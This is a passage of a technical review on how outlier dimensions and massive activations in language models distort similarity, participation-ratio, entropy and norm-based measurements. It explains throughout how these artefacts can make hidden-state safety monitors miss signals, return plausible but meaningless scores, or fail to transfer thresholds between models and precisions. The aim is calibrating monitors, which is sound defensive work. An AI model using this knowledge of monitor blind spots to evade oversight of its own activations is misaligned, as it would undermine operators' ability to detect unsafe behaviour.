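Unlike a massive activation, an outlier dimension is large at most tokens, so skipping the affected tokens would remove most of the text. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found abnormally large values in BERT's outlier dimensions at up to 95% of the tokens in a Wikipedia corpus.

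Skipping only the first token is not enough either. Timkey and van Schijndel report that first tokens in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, but the average is still 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens at all other positions.

Averaging a text's hidden states, a common way to get one vector per input, makes outlier dimensions more prominent. The large value shared by all the tokens stays the same, while the other values partly cancel. In the 768-dimensional example with m = 28, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, but two averages, each over ten independent tokens, would have a cosine of 0.91. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real increase should be smaller.

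Averaging over tokens can also make a massive activation look like an outlier dimension. With the LLaMA-2-7B values used earlier, the first token's 2,622 and −1,547 become 131 and −77 in the average of a 20-token input. Two unrelated inputs of that length would then have a cosine above 0.99. Masking the spike tokens helps in this case, so an operator can distinguish it from an outlier dimension by masking them and checking whether the average cosine between unrelated texts falls.

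High baseline similarity persists in recent models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states in both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Qwen3-8B has massive activations in most of its layers, so either these or outlier dimensions could contribute to its figure.

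### Why large values line up with single dimensions

A model can work equally well with its residual stream rotated, which would spread a large value over all dimensions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic investigated why trained models nonetheless favour the coordinates in which their developers store the weights. Their paper, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions.

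They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. If a model has no preferred coordinates, each feature points in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are roughly normally distributed. A sum of such features is also roughly normal, so its kurtosis is about 3. A single value of 28 among 767 standard normal values raises the kurtosis to about 197. The kurtosis of the real hidden states was far from 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

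They then tested whether LayerNorm or limited numerical precision caused the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Precision was a possible cause because adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, which might favour keeping large features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks performed as well as the original. In the models trained this way, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, while the large values reappeared in the coordinates the blocks used for their calculations.

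The training algorithm, Adam, is the main remaining candidate explanation because it scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this conclusion provisional, and they did not test it by training a model with a different optimizer.

Rotating the hidden states would not correct a similarity score, because rotation does not change cosine or distance. It would also make the score harder to correct, because per-dimension standardization relies on the excess sitting in a few known coordinates. If a rotation spread the excess evenly over 768 coordinates, none would stand out, and an operator would have to find and remove the dominant direction instead.

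### Whether the dimensions are noise

Timkey and van Schijndel also set one dimension in one layer to zero at a time, for each of the last four layers, and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between the dimensions' contribution to the cosine and their influence on the predictions was smaller.

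Kovaleva and colleagues seem to find the opposite. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions by their criterion, 308 and 381. Disabling both in all 12 layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling BERT's two dimensions after fine-tuning on a sentence-similarity test lowered its score from 88.8 to 44.7. When they disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT largely adapted and lost at most 2.9 points on any of the tasks.

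Most of the disagreement comes from how many layers each team changed. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outlier dimensions in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model, but the damage grew as they included earlier layers. Removing one dimension throughout GPT-2 raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, while removing six increased its perplexity more than 300-fold. A dimension can have little effect on predictions at one layer and still be essential to the network as a whole.

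Removing outlier dimensions from the last layer can reduce accuracy, though. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), whose *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* is the source of the word-frequency explanation mentioned earlier, zeroed all last-layer outlier dimensions at once in each of eight models. Next-token accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, which has 38 such dimensions, and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, which has 36. It hardly changed in OPT-13B (42.7% to 42.5%), which has only four, or Gemma-9B (48.4% to 48.0%), which has six. Removing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

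In most of these models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those dimensions in Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. In the complete model, these dimensions add about as much to the score of "the" when the model predicts "States" as when it predicts "the". The other dimensions have to outweigh that contribution whenever a rarer word fits better.

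So the model uses these dimensions, but they add a largely constant bias towards common words, which carries little information about a particular prompt. Setting each dimension to its average value instead of zero, as in the test on LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations, would show whether a monitor can safely ignore them.

### Cosine against rank-based measures

A monitor can also leave the hidden states unchanged and use a different similarity measure. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each vector's values with their ranks, so a value of 180 counts the same as any other value that ranks highest in its vector. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares nineteen measures on nineteen models that turn a text into one vector, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with known relations.

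The benefit depended on the share of total variance in the most variable dimension. In the nine models where that share exceeded 1%, agreement with the known relations averaged 0.324 for cosine, and the rank-based measure improved it by 0.053. In the other ten, even the best alternative to cosine improved agreement by only 0.001. Across all nineteen models, the share of variance and the best alternative's gain had a rank correlation of 0.86. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension, an average cosine of 0.996 between random texts, and a gain of 0.148.

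Parupudi tested whether the dominant directions cause the problem by removing the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine affected models, agreement for cosine rose to 0.417 and the best alternative's advantage shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other ten models, which did not need the correction, removing the top directions slightly lowered agreement.

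Multilingual BERT shows why the average cosine alone is a poor guide to choosing a similarity measure. Parupudi counts it among the ten models that do not need an alternative to cosine similarity, but Hämmerl and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.73 in its eighth layer, 0.39 of it from one dimension. The two results are compatible if that dimension is large but nearly constant, although the difference could also come from the choice of layer.

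### Scoring an input against a reference vector

A cosine score is hard to interpret without the average score of unrelated texts at the same layer. A cosine of 0.95 is far above the average of 0.13 for random pairs in Word2Vec, but below the average in layer 11 of XLNet. The rule described earlier for finding secondary sinks, a cosine above 0.95 with the first token, could flag ordinary tokens in such a layer.

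A constant offset affects a monitor with a fixed threshold more than one that only ranks inputs. Holmström and colleagues calculated a score from each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in 21 models. Subtracting the layer's mean vector beforehand changed the score by only 0.003 on average.

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, avoids the constant offset because equal values cancel in the subtraction, but dimensions that vary still affect it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2's layer 9, distances computed without the three most variable dimensions explained only 0.2% of the variance in the full distances, compared with 99% in BERT's last layer. GPT-2's massive activations on the first token probably account for part of its low figure. In Parupudi's comparison, Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine similarity.

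More seriously, a monitor that relies on raw cosine similarity could miss a safety signal altogether. In Qwen3-8B and several other models, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. A classifier given only those two directions could not tell which of ten languages a text was in, while one given only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. They tested language, not unsafe behaviour, so the risk to safety monitoring is an inference from their results.

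An operator can check whether a few dimensions dominate the similarity to a reference vector by splitting the score into per-dimension terms. If they supply most of the score, or most of its variation between inputs, the monitor should standardize both vectors before comparing them. A rank-based measure is an alternative when there is no reference data for calculating means and standard deviations, though it often did worse than standardization in Timkey and van Schijndel's word-similarity tests.

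## Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: effective dimension and entropy set by one dimension or one token

A monitor can also estimate how many directions a set of hidden states occupies, commonly with the participation ratio or matrix entropy. A sudden fall in either measure might mean that the model has started to treat different inputs alike, or that further training has damaged it. But in models with massive activations, a few dimensions or a single token can determine both measures.

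The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of this matrix are the variances along its principal directions, and

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k, so it is 1 when one direction has all the variance.

### One direction with nearly all the variance

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) audited measurements from their own research on how language models represent refusal and moral judgment. The table covers tokens from the text itself, not template markers. It shows the share of variance in each model's most variable dimension, and the participation ratio before and after per-dimension standardization.

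| Model | Share of variance in the top dimension | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% (dimension 458) | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% (dimension 788) | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

Dimension 788 is also one of the three dimensions that carry massive activations in Llama 3 8B.

The raw ratios are lower than they would be if the dimensions varied independently with the shares in the second column. For Qwen2.5-7B, a top share of 59% would then give a ratio between 1.9 and 2.9, depending on how the other 41% was spread. The measured ratio rounds to 1.0, which requires one direction with more than 97% of the variance. For Llama-3.1-8B, a top share of 32% would give a ratio of at least 3.2, but the measured ratio is 1.5, which implies a direction with about 80% of the variance.

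Reblitz-Richardson writes that one dimension carries essentially all the variance in these two models, which doesn't fit the reported shares. However, one direction could carry it if several large dimensions vary together, which is expected because the step-up blocks write massive activations in nearly fixed ratios. Suppose two dimensions have the values 1.2t and t, where t varies between hidden states. Their variances are in the ratio 1.44 to 1, so the first dimension has 59% of the total. But every point lies on a single line, so one eigenvector accounts for all the variance and the participation ratio is exactly 1. If the two dimensions had the same variances but were uncorrelated, the ratio would be 1.9.

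After standardization, three dimensions that vary in lockstep account for only 3/4,096 of Llama-3.1-8B's total variance, or 0.07%. However, 39 and 89 are not necessarily the true dimensions of the data, because standardization gives dimensions that hardly vary as much weight as the others. This weighting also more than doubled the ratio in OLMo-3, where no dimension dominates.

### A baseline that no direction can beat

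The audit first tested whether the direction associated with refusal lies inside a "moral subspace", the three-dimensional space spanned by differences between average hidden states on moral datasets. The test measures the length of the unit refusal vector's projection onto this subspace, which is 0 if the vector is orthogonal to the subspace and 1 if it lies entirely inside.

To judge whether an overlap was meaningful, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the hidden states and used the 95th percentile of their scores as the threshold. Hidden states vary more along some directions than others, so almost any overlap would look meaningful when compared with directions drawn uniformly at random.

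In Qwen2.5-7B, this threshold was 0.92. If one direction accounts for over 97% of the variance, nearly every random draw points along it, and so do the directions that define the subspace. Two of the model's supposedly distinct directions, one for ethics and one for morality, had an absolute cosine of 0.90. A refusal direction with a score of 0.5 would look unrelated to morality under this test, but so would almost anything else, and the test would return a plausible number without any error.

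The evidence of saturation is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the threshold was 0.36, well below the ceiling. The audit nevertheless describes both Llama and Qwen as saturated. That description fits Llama better in a second test, which compares pairs of directions by cosine. The threshold in that test was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3.

### The token where the model decides to refuse

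Reblitz-Richardson locates a chat model's decision to refuse at a control token just before the answer, such as the header that opens the assistant's turn. Llama-3.1-8B shows no sign of the artefact at this token. Its threshold in the projection test was 0.148, and standardization lowered it only to 0.114. The table gives participation ratios from a later sample of 240 texts per model (128 for GPT-OSS-20B).

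| Model | Decision token, raw | Decision token, standardized | Last content token | Average of content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | – | – |

The content columns seem inconsistent with the 1.0 and 1.5 in the first table, which also come from content positions. The audit does not explain the discrepancy. The first sample may have included spike tokens, since the recommended repair excludes sink tokens in addition to standardizing. If so, some of the rise from 1.0 to 39 may come from excluding those tokens rather than from standardizing.

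The ratios at the decision token are low because many dimensions share the variance and are strongly correlated, not because one dimension has most of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each dimension's values independently across the texts, which preserves the variances but destroys the correlations. The real ratios were only 4% to 8% of the shuffled ones. For the three models with 240 texts, this implies a shuffled ratio between about 205 and 225, close to the maximum of 239 that 240 texts allow. If one dimension had 59% of the variance, the shuffled ratio could not exceed about 3.

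A narrow set of directions also makes projection scores hard to interpret. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson projected each of several known moral directions onto the space spanned by the others. They scored 0.40 to 0.47 at the decision token, below the random threshold of 0.557 (0.52 after standardization). Because known moral directions scored below the random threshold, a low score for refusal cannot show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

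Other work finds that position matters too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared directions for negation across four languages, at one layer and position per model. In two Gemma models, a single dimension substantially inflated the similarity between the languages' directions. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the top dimension changed the average cosine similarity by at most 0.002.

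*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions held 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2. In Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds of directions, and activations never exceeded about 40, although other studies find massive activations in that model. The difference might be due to the BOS token, which Llama's tokenizer normally adds and Qwen's and GPT-2's do not. A study that records only ordinary words would miss massive activations on that token.

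### How far the audit can be trusted

Reblitz-Richardson also tried a second repair, removing each dimension with more than 5% of the variance. In one case this reversed the result. After standardization, refusal overlapped with the moral subspace more than the control directions did (0.20 against 0.10), but after removal it overlapped less (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). The two repairs disagreed in the same way on Llama. In such cases the audit recommends measuring at another position or with another prompt format, because standardization can also flatten real differences in variance between dimensions.

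The participation ratio is also statistically biased. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that noise in the measured vectors raises the ratio by adding a little variance in every direction, while a finite sample lowers it by making the eigenvalues look more unequal than they are. It corrects for this by splitting the data into two halves and calculating the ratio from the covariance between them. A fixed threshold is unreliable with few texts. With 64 samples, the ratio cannot exceed 63, and Reblitz-Richardson found that content tokens with ratios of 22 to 29 failed a threshold of 30 even though those ratios were above what sampling would produce.

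All this comes from one author and one research programme. The panel has four models, two of which provide the evidence for the saturated baseline, with OLMo-3 as the contrast. The audit contains only the errors that someone caught, so it gives no estimate of how many remain. One of the errors was in the author's own published work, where a measure of fragility differed between late and early layers by a factor of 7 to 15. Rescaling the hidden states to a common root mean square reduced the factor to about 2, so most of the difference came from the size of the activations.

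### How one token fixes the entropy of a layer

The audit compares many texts at chosen positions. Matrix entropy usually describes the tokens of a single input, where one spike token is enough to distort it. Arrange the hidden states of T tokens as the rows of a matrix X with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let

p_j = σ_j² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Each p_j is the share of the total squared norm along one direction. The entropy H is zero if all tokens lie along one line and reaches its maximum if they spread evenly over all available directions. The exponential of H is the effective rank. Unlike the participation ratio, H is computed here without first subtracting the mean vector.

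*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves how far a large token lowers this entropy. Let the first token x₀ have squared norm M, and let the squared norms of all the others add up to R. The largest squared singular value σ₁² is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, so any particular v gives a lower bound. Choose the direction of the first token, v = x₀/‖x₀‖. The first entry of Xv is then ‖x₀‖, whose square is M, and the other entries can only add to the sum of squares. Hence σ₁² ≥ M. The squared singular values of X add up to M + R, so

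p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

If other tokens point partly along x₀, the bound rises to (M + αR)/(M + R), where α is the share of R that lies in that direction.

For example, suppose the first token has norm 100, the others have norm 1, and all the tokens are at right angles to one another. Without the first token, the entropy would be at its maximum. With it, the values are as follows.

| Tokens in the input | Share of the top direction | Entropy as a share of its maximum | Effective rank |
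|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 13% | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, 999 of the 1,000 tokens have no overlap, but an analyst who saw that row might conclude that the layer had compressed them all into two or three directions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports near-zero entropy in the middle layers of its baseline model and takes this as a sign that the token representations have collapsed into a few directions, but one token with a large norm could produce the same result.

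### Six models and an ablation

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* compared entropy, attention and the first token's norm at every layer of Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B, using about 7,500 grade-school maths problems. Entropy dropped where the first token's norm jumped relative to the others, and recovered as the norms evened out near the final layer. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the norm and in entropy averaged −0.9. The correlation with attention sinks was weaker, at 0.58. The researchers saw similar curves on code, ordinary prose and harder maths, and in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though they tested these larger models on only one prompt.

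Gemma 7B reached the same result in an unusual way. Its first token has a large norm from the start, and the early layers shrink the other tokens instead of enlarging the first. A monitor that tracks only the first token's norm would record little change while entropy fell.

To test causation, the researchers removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the layer where that token's massive activations appear. In Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The first token's norm remained within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the share of attention heads with a sink at that token fell from at least 85% to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several steps, so removing one step restored only part of the entropy. In a separate test on Pythia 410M, capping the largest value at progressively lower levels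 raised entropy.

Entropy depends strongly on one token in these models, but it is unclear how much remains after the ablation, because the paper's text gives the values in bits while its plots show entropy relative to the maximum. If the remaining 0.5 is in bits, the effective rank without massive activations is 1.4, which would mean that the ordinary tokens are almost parallel. If it means half the maximum, the effective rank for a 200-token input is about 14. The ablation also changes everything downstream, including attention, so the result is not the entropy of the ordinary tokens in the unmodified model.

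### Compressed content or one large token

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, pooled about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts in an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 dimensions. Fewer than 1% of the tokens can have been first tokens, yet at layer 14 of 28 one direction held 99.5% of the variance and the effective rank was 1.06. Wang then rescaled every token's activation vector to the same length, which keeps all the tokens but stops a few from outweighing the rest.

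| Qwen3-0.6B | Effective rank, raw | Effective rank, equal lengths | RankMe, raw | RankMe, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 | 1.06 | 309 | 120 | 718 |
| Last layer | 193 | 192 | 771 | 765 |

Rescaling raised the effective rank of the middle layer, layer 14, from almost 1 to above that of the last layer. RankMe, a related measure, uses singular values instead of their squares, so it is less sensitive to one dominant direction. By RankMe, layer 14 is still slightly below the last layer after rescaling. The ordinary tokens may therefore be mildly compressed in this model, but any such compression is tiny compared with the apparent collapse in the raw numbers.

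The way entropy changes within a layer supports this. *Layer by Layer* (2025), an influential account of the mid-layer "compression valley", measured entropy after each step. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks often showed only mild compression, while entropy dropped markedly once the model added them to the residual stream. The paper interprets this as information filtering, but the residual sum also carries massive activations through the middle layers, so the same pattern would appear even if no information were lost.

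*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proposes that the large token has a function in the network. Early layers mix information between tokens. Massive activations then create attention sinks, which limit further mixing while the middle layers work on a compressed representation, and the late layers refine each token for prediction. The ablation in Llama 3 8B supports the claim about sinks. As evidence that compression is useful, the paper reports that hidden states from 25% to 75% of the way through the network did best on 32 embedding tasks, such as retrieval and classification, beating early or late layers by 10% to 20%.

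The overlap between the best layers and the low-entropy layers does not show that low entropy makes those layers good. The ablation measured norms, entropy and attention, but not whether removing the massive activations made embeddings worse. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sentence meanings separated cleanly only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise, and concluded that embeddings are not best where entropy is lowest. The account could still be right about how sinks regulate the exchange of information between tokens, even if the content keeps most of its dimensions.

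Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, ran multiple-choice prompts from 12 datasets through 14 models and measured the effective rank of the covariance between token positions. The rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose. Eliasof interprets this as the model first compressing the prompt and then comparing the answers.

The layer of the minimum stayed the same when Eliasof reworded the prompts, reordered the answers, replaced the correct answer, or told the model to inspect the options instead of choosing one. Eliasof treats this stability as evidence of a general stage of computation, but a massive activation on the first token would be equally stable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum was about 11% of the way through the network, or layer 4, which is where this model's first step-up block adds its massive activations. The match is suggestive rather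 than exact, because Eliasof sampled only nine depths in that comparison.

One of Eliasof's checks scales every token to the same length, but only after subtracting the average over tokens, so a large token can still affect the result. In a 100-token prompt whose first token has norm 1,000 and whose other tokens have norm 1, the average has a length of about 10 and points along the first token. Subtracting it gives every other token the same large component, so 99% of each one's squared length lies along a single direction. Scaling cannot undo this, so the calculation would have to scale the tokens before subtracting the average, or leave out the first token.

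Eliasof's evidence about the later layers does not depend on this. Replacing the answers with placeholders weakened the covariance between them in the late layers. Copying the hidden states of a different candidate answer into the prompt made the model prefer that candidate in about one example in ten. These results fit the idea that late layers compare answers, whatever causes the earlier dip.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses matrix entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up text generation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy dropped sharply after the first layer and peaked around layer 27. A rule that favours high entropy may partly select for layers where the first token is less dominant.

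Even when spike tokens are controlled for, damage to a model can raise its effective rank. Wang rescaled these tokens and then trained Qwen3-0.6B in ways designed to damage it. Training repeatedly on eight examples made the loss on unseen text 75% higher than in a healthy run, but raised the effective rank from 175 to 329. An excessive learning rate increased the loss by about 25%, while the effective rank stayed within the noise and a centred version of RankMe fell. The model with the highest loss therefore had the highest effective rank, and an alarm triggered only by a drop in effective rank would have missed the damage in both runs.

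## Twenty-seven open checkpoints: peak size by model family and training

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the largest activation was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B-it. Qwen3-32B, which is similar in size to both, peaked at 35,328.

The study covers 27 checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) from eight model families. The main comparison uses 24 of them, and the other three are instruction-tuned models compared separately. Each model processed the same 5,000 texts, nearly all cut to 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, reference works, Chinese and other languages. Hooks, small pieces of code that read values as the model computes them, recorded the embeddings, the hidden state after each layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks,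 the inputs to the feed-forward gates and the output of the final normalization. The peak is the largest magnitude in any of these places. It was in a hidden state in 22 of the 24 checkpoints in the main comparison.

A maximum over millions of tokens could come from one odd text. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the scan on five random subsets of 1,000 texts for each of four models. The standard deviation of the peaks was at most 10% of their average, much smaller than the differences between models. Much longer inputs could still produce larger values.

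The table shows ten of the checkpoints. For some models the values come from a representative layer, so the model's overall peak may be higher. The third column gives the magnitude that 10% of the values in the layer exceed, a rough measure of ordinary size. The last two columns are derived from the published values.

| Model | Largest value | Magnitude exceeded by 10% of values | Largest value relative to that magnitude | Largest value relative to the median of its own token |
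|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 317 | 2,200 | 22,300 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 299 | 530 | 1,290 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 12.0 | 3,600 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 3.61 | 9,800 | 2,850 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 1.32 | 13,400 | 5,630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 1.37 | 9,700 | 2,650 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 1.37 | 5,800 | 570 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.099 | 15,300 | 2,620 |
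| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 5.48 | 170 | 280 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.595 | 220 | 180 |

Ordinary values differ between models almost as much as the peaks do. The 10% magnitude is about 3,200 times as large in Gemma-3-27B-it as in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Relative to that magnitude, Qwen3-30B-A3B has the most extreme peak in the table, although Gemma's peak is 460 times as large in absolute terms. A norm threshold would therefore not transfer between these two models even if the monitor excluded every spike token.

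An alarm threshold also does not transfer between versions of a model family. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the listed peak rose from 13,248 in Qwen2.5 to 17,664 in Qwen3, then fell to 956 in Qwen3.5. If an operator set an alarm at twice the Qwen3-8B peak and then switched to Qwen3.5-9B, the new model's peak would have to rise 37-fold to trigger it. On Gemma-3-27B-it, some of the ordinary texts in the survey would trigger the same alarm. Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks, but Gemma 2 9B has a smaller peak than Gemma 2 2B.

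Chen and colleagues describe two patterns across layers. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the largest value jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more gradually and often peaks late. They sorted the models by eye, so the boundary between the two groups is approximate. Owen and colleagues had already noticed a steady rise in several Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Excluding one step-up layer from a monitor does not solve the problem when the rise is gradual.

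### Four checkpoints outside the usual definition

By the survey's count, 20 of the 24 main checkpoints have massive activations under the usual definition. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B and three Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

Whether Qwen2.5-1.5B passes the test depends on which median the test uses. Chen and colleagues divide the peak by the median of the token that carries it, which is 13.9, and get a ratio of about 570, below the required 1,000. The original definition uses the median of the whole hidden state. Only 10% of values in this layer exceed 1.37, so the overall median must be lower than that and the ratio must be above 5,800, which would pass. The model's spike token is large in most dimensions, so removing a handful of them would leave much of the excess in place.

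The Qwen3.5 9B model fails because its peak is only 280 times the median of its token. Its peak of 956 easily clears the absolute threshold of 100. Chen and colleagues say all three Qwen3.5 models fail because their activations are small overall, but that does not fit the 9B model, whose ordinary values are about four times as large as those of Qwen3-8B.

Two checkpoints listed as passing in the survey seem to fail its test. The published values give a peak-to-median ratio of about 59 for Gemma-2-2B and 740 for Qwen3.5-27B. If the second figure is right, no Qwen3.5 model in the survey passes. A monitor should therefore record the peak and the median separately instead of relying on a pass-or-fail label.

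### What 16-bit and 8-bit logs lose

Models usually compute hidden states in a 16-bit number format, and logs may store them in the same format. Float16 cannot represent magnitudes above 65,504 and turns larger ones into infinity. Peak activations in Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-3-4B-it (245,760) and Gemma-3-27B-it exceed this limit. Owen and colleagues had to run their Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision for this reason. A single infinite value makes a layer's norm infinite and its variance undefined.

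Sums of squares overflow at much smaller values. If a log's values are squared in float16, the overflow starts at 256, because 256 squared is 65,536, which is too large for the format. Only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B stays below 256 in the table.

Bfloat16 covers about the same range as 32-bit floats but keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the values it can represent are 2^(e−7) apart. The Gemma peak of 696,320 lies between 2^19 and 2^20, where the step is 2^12, or 4,096. If the model adds an update smaller than 2,048 to that value in bfloat16, the result rounds back to 696,320, and the update is lost from both the model's computation and the log.

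The survey was probably run in bfloat16, because that format can represent every peak in the table exactly and the ten largest values listed for Gemma-3-27B-it are all 696,320.

Storing the norm in bfloat16 can hide the rest of the vector too. Suppose a token has one value of 696,320 and its other dimensions have a combined length of 50,000. The norm is about 698,100, which bfloat16 rounds to 696,320, the norm the vector would have if all the other dimensions were zero.

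Even 32-bit arithmetic can lose ordinary values. The square of 696,320 is about 4.85 × 10^11, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 32,768 apart. If the code adds squares one at a time after the peak, any value with magnitude below 128 leaves the sum unchanged. Summing in 64-bit precision avoids this, as does keeping a separate sum for the largest values.

Eight-bit storage is coarser still. If the largest value sets a single scale for the layer, the levels for Gemma-3-27B-it are about 5,500 apart. More than 99% of the layer's values are below 610 and would round to zero.

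Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of 8-bit storage on eight models. They scored each by the ratio, in decibels, of the sum of squares of the original values to that of the rounding errors, so a higher score means less error. When the largest value set the scale, most models with medium or high peaks scored roughly 10 to 14 dB. When the storage cut off the top 0.1% of values, scores fell to 0.2–0.4 dB.

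The score has the same weakness as the norm, so its apparent support for keeping the peak may be misleading. If massive activations hold 90% to 96% of the sum of squares, losing everything else gives a score of 10 to 14 dB, while losing only the massive activations gives 0.2 to 0.5 dB. These figures closely match the measurements. For monitoring ordinary tokens, the storage method with the worse score is probably better.

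### Experts, instruction tuning and training length

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks. Chen and colleagues compared two such models with ordinary ("dense") models of similar total size. The peak in the dense Qwen3-32B was 23.4 times that in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The peak in the dense Qwen3.5-27B was 14.0 times that in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which implies a peak of about 1,850 for the dense model.

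They caution that two pairs are not enough to show that expert routing is the cause. In the Qwen3 pair, the mixture-of-experts model's ordinary values are also about 36 times smaller, at least in the listed layers, so it seems to have a smaller hidden state overall rather than weaker outliers. Routing alone also does not keep the peak low, since the mixture-of-experts models gpt-oss-20b and Ling-mini have peaks of 43,008 and up to 10,240.

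The comparison for instruction tuning covers three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Qwen2.5 | Peak before instruction tuning | Peak after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| 7B | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| 32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |

The difference at 7B is exactly one bfloat16 step, so it may be only rounding. At 32B, the tuned model's peak equals the value listed for a representative layer of the base model, which suggests that tuning removed an extra peak and left the rest unchanged. Chen and colleagues also find that tuning mainly changes the late layers, while the high values in the middle layers stay the same. A threshold for a middle layer may therefore need less adjustment after instruction tuning than one for a late layer, though all three pairs of base and tuned models come from one family.

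Vision-language versions of Qwen2.5 had lower peaks than the text-only models, by a factor of 1.6 at 7B and 1.4 at 32B. This comparison includes only two pairs of models.

The peak rose with longer training in one model and fell in another. In Ling-mini, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024, 9,600 and then 10,240 after 20 trillion. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a peak of 3,818 when they trained a Llama-style 7B model on 100 billion tokens, but 1,848 when they trained it on 200 billion instead. Differences in the learning-rate schedule could be one reason for the opposite trends.

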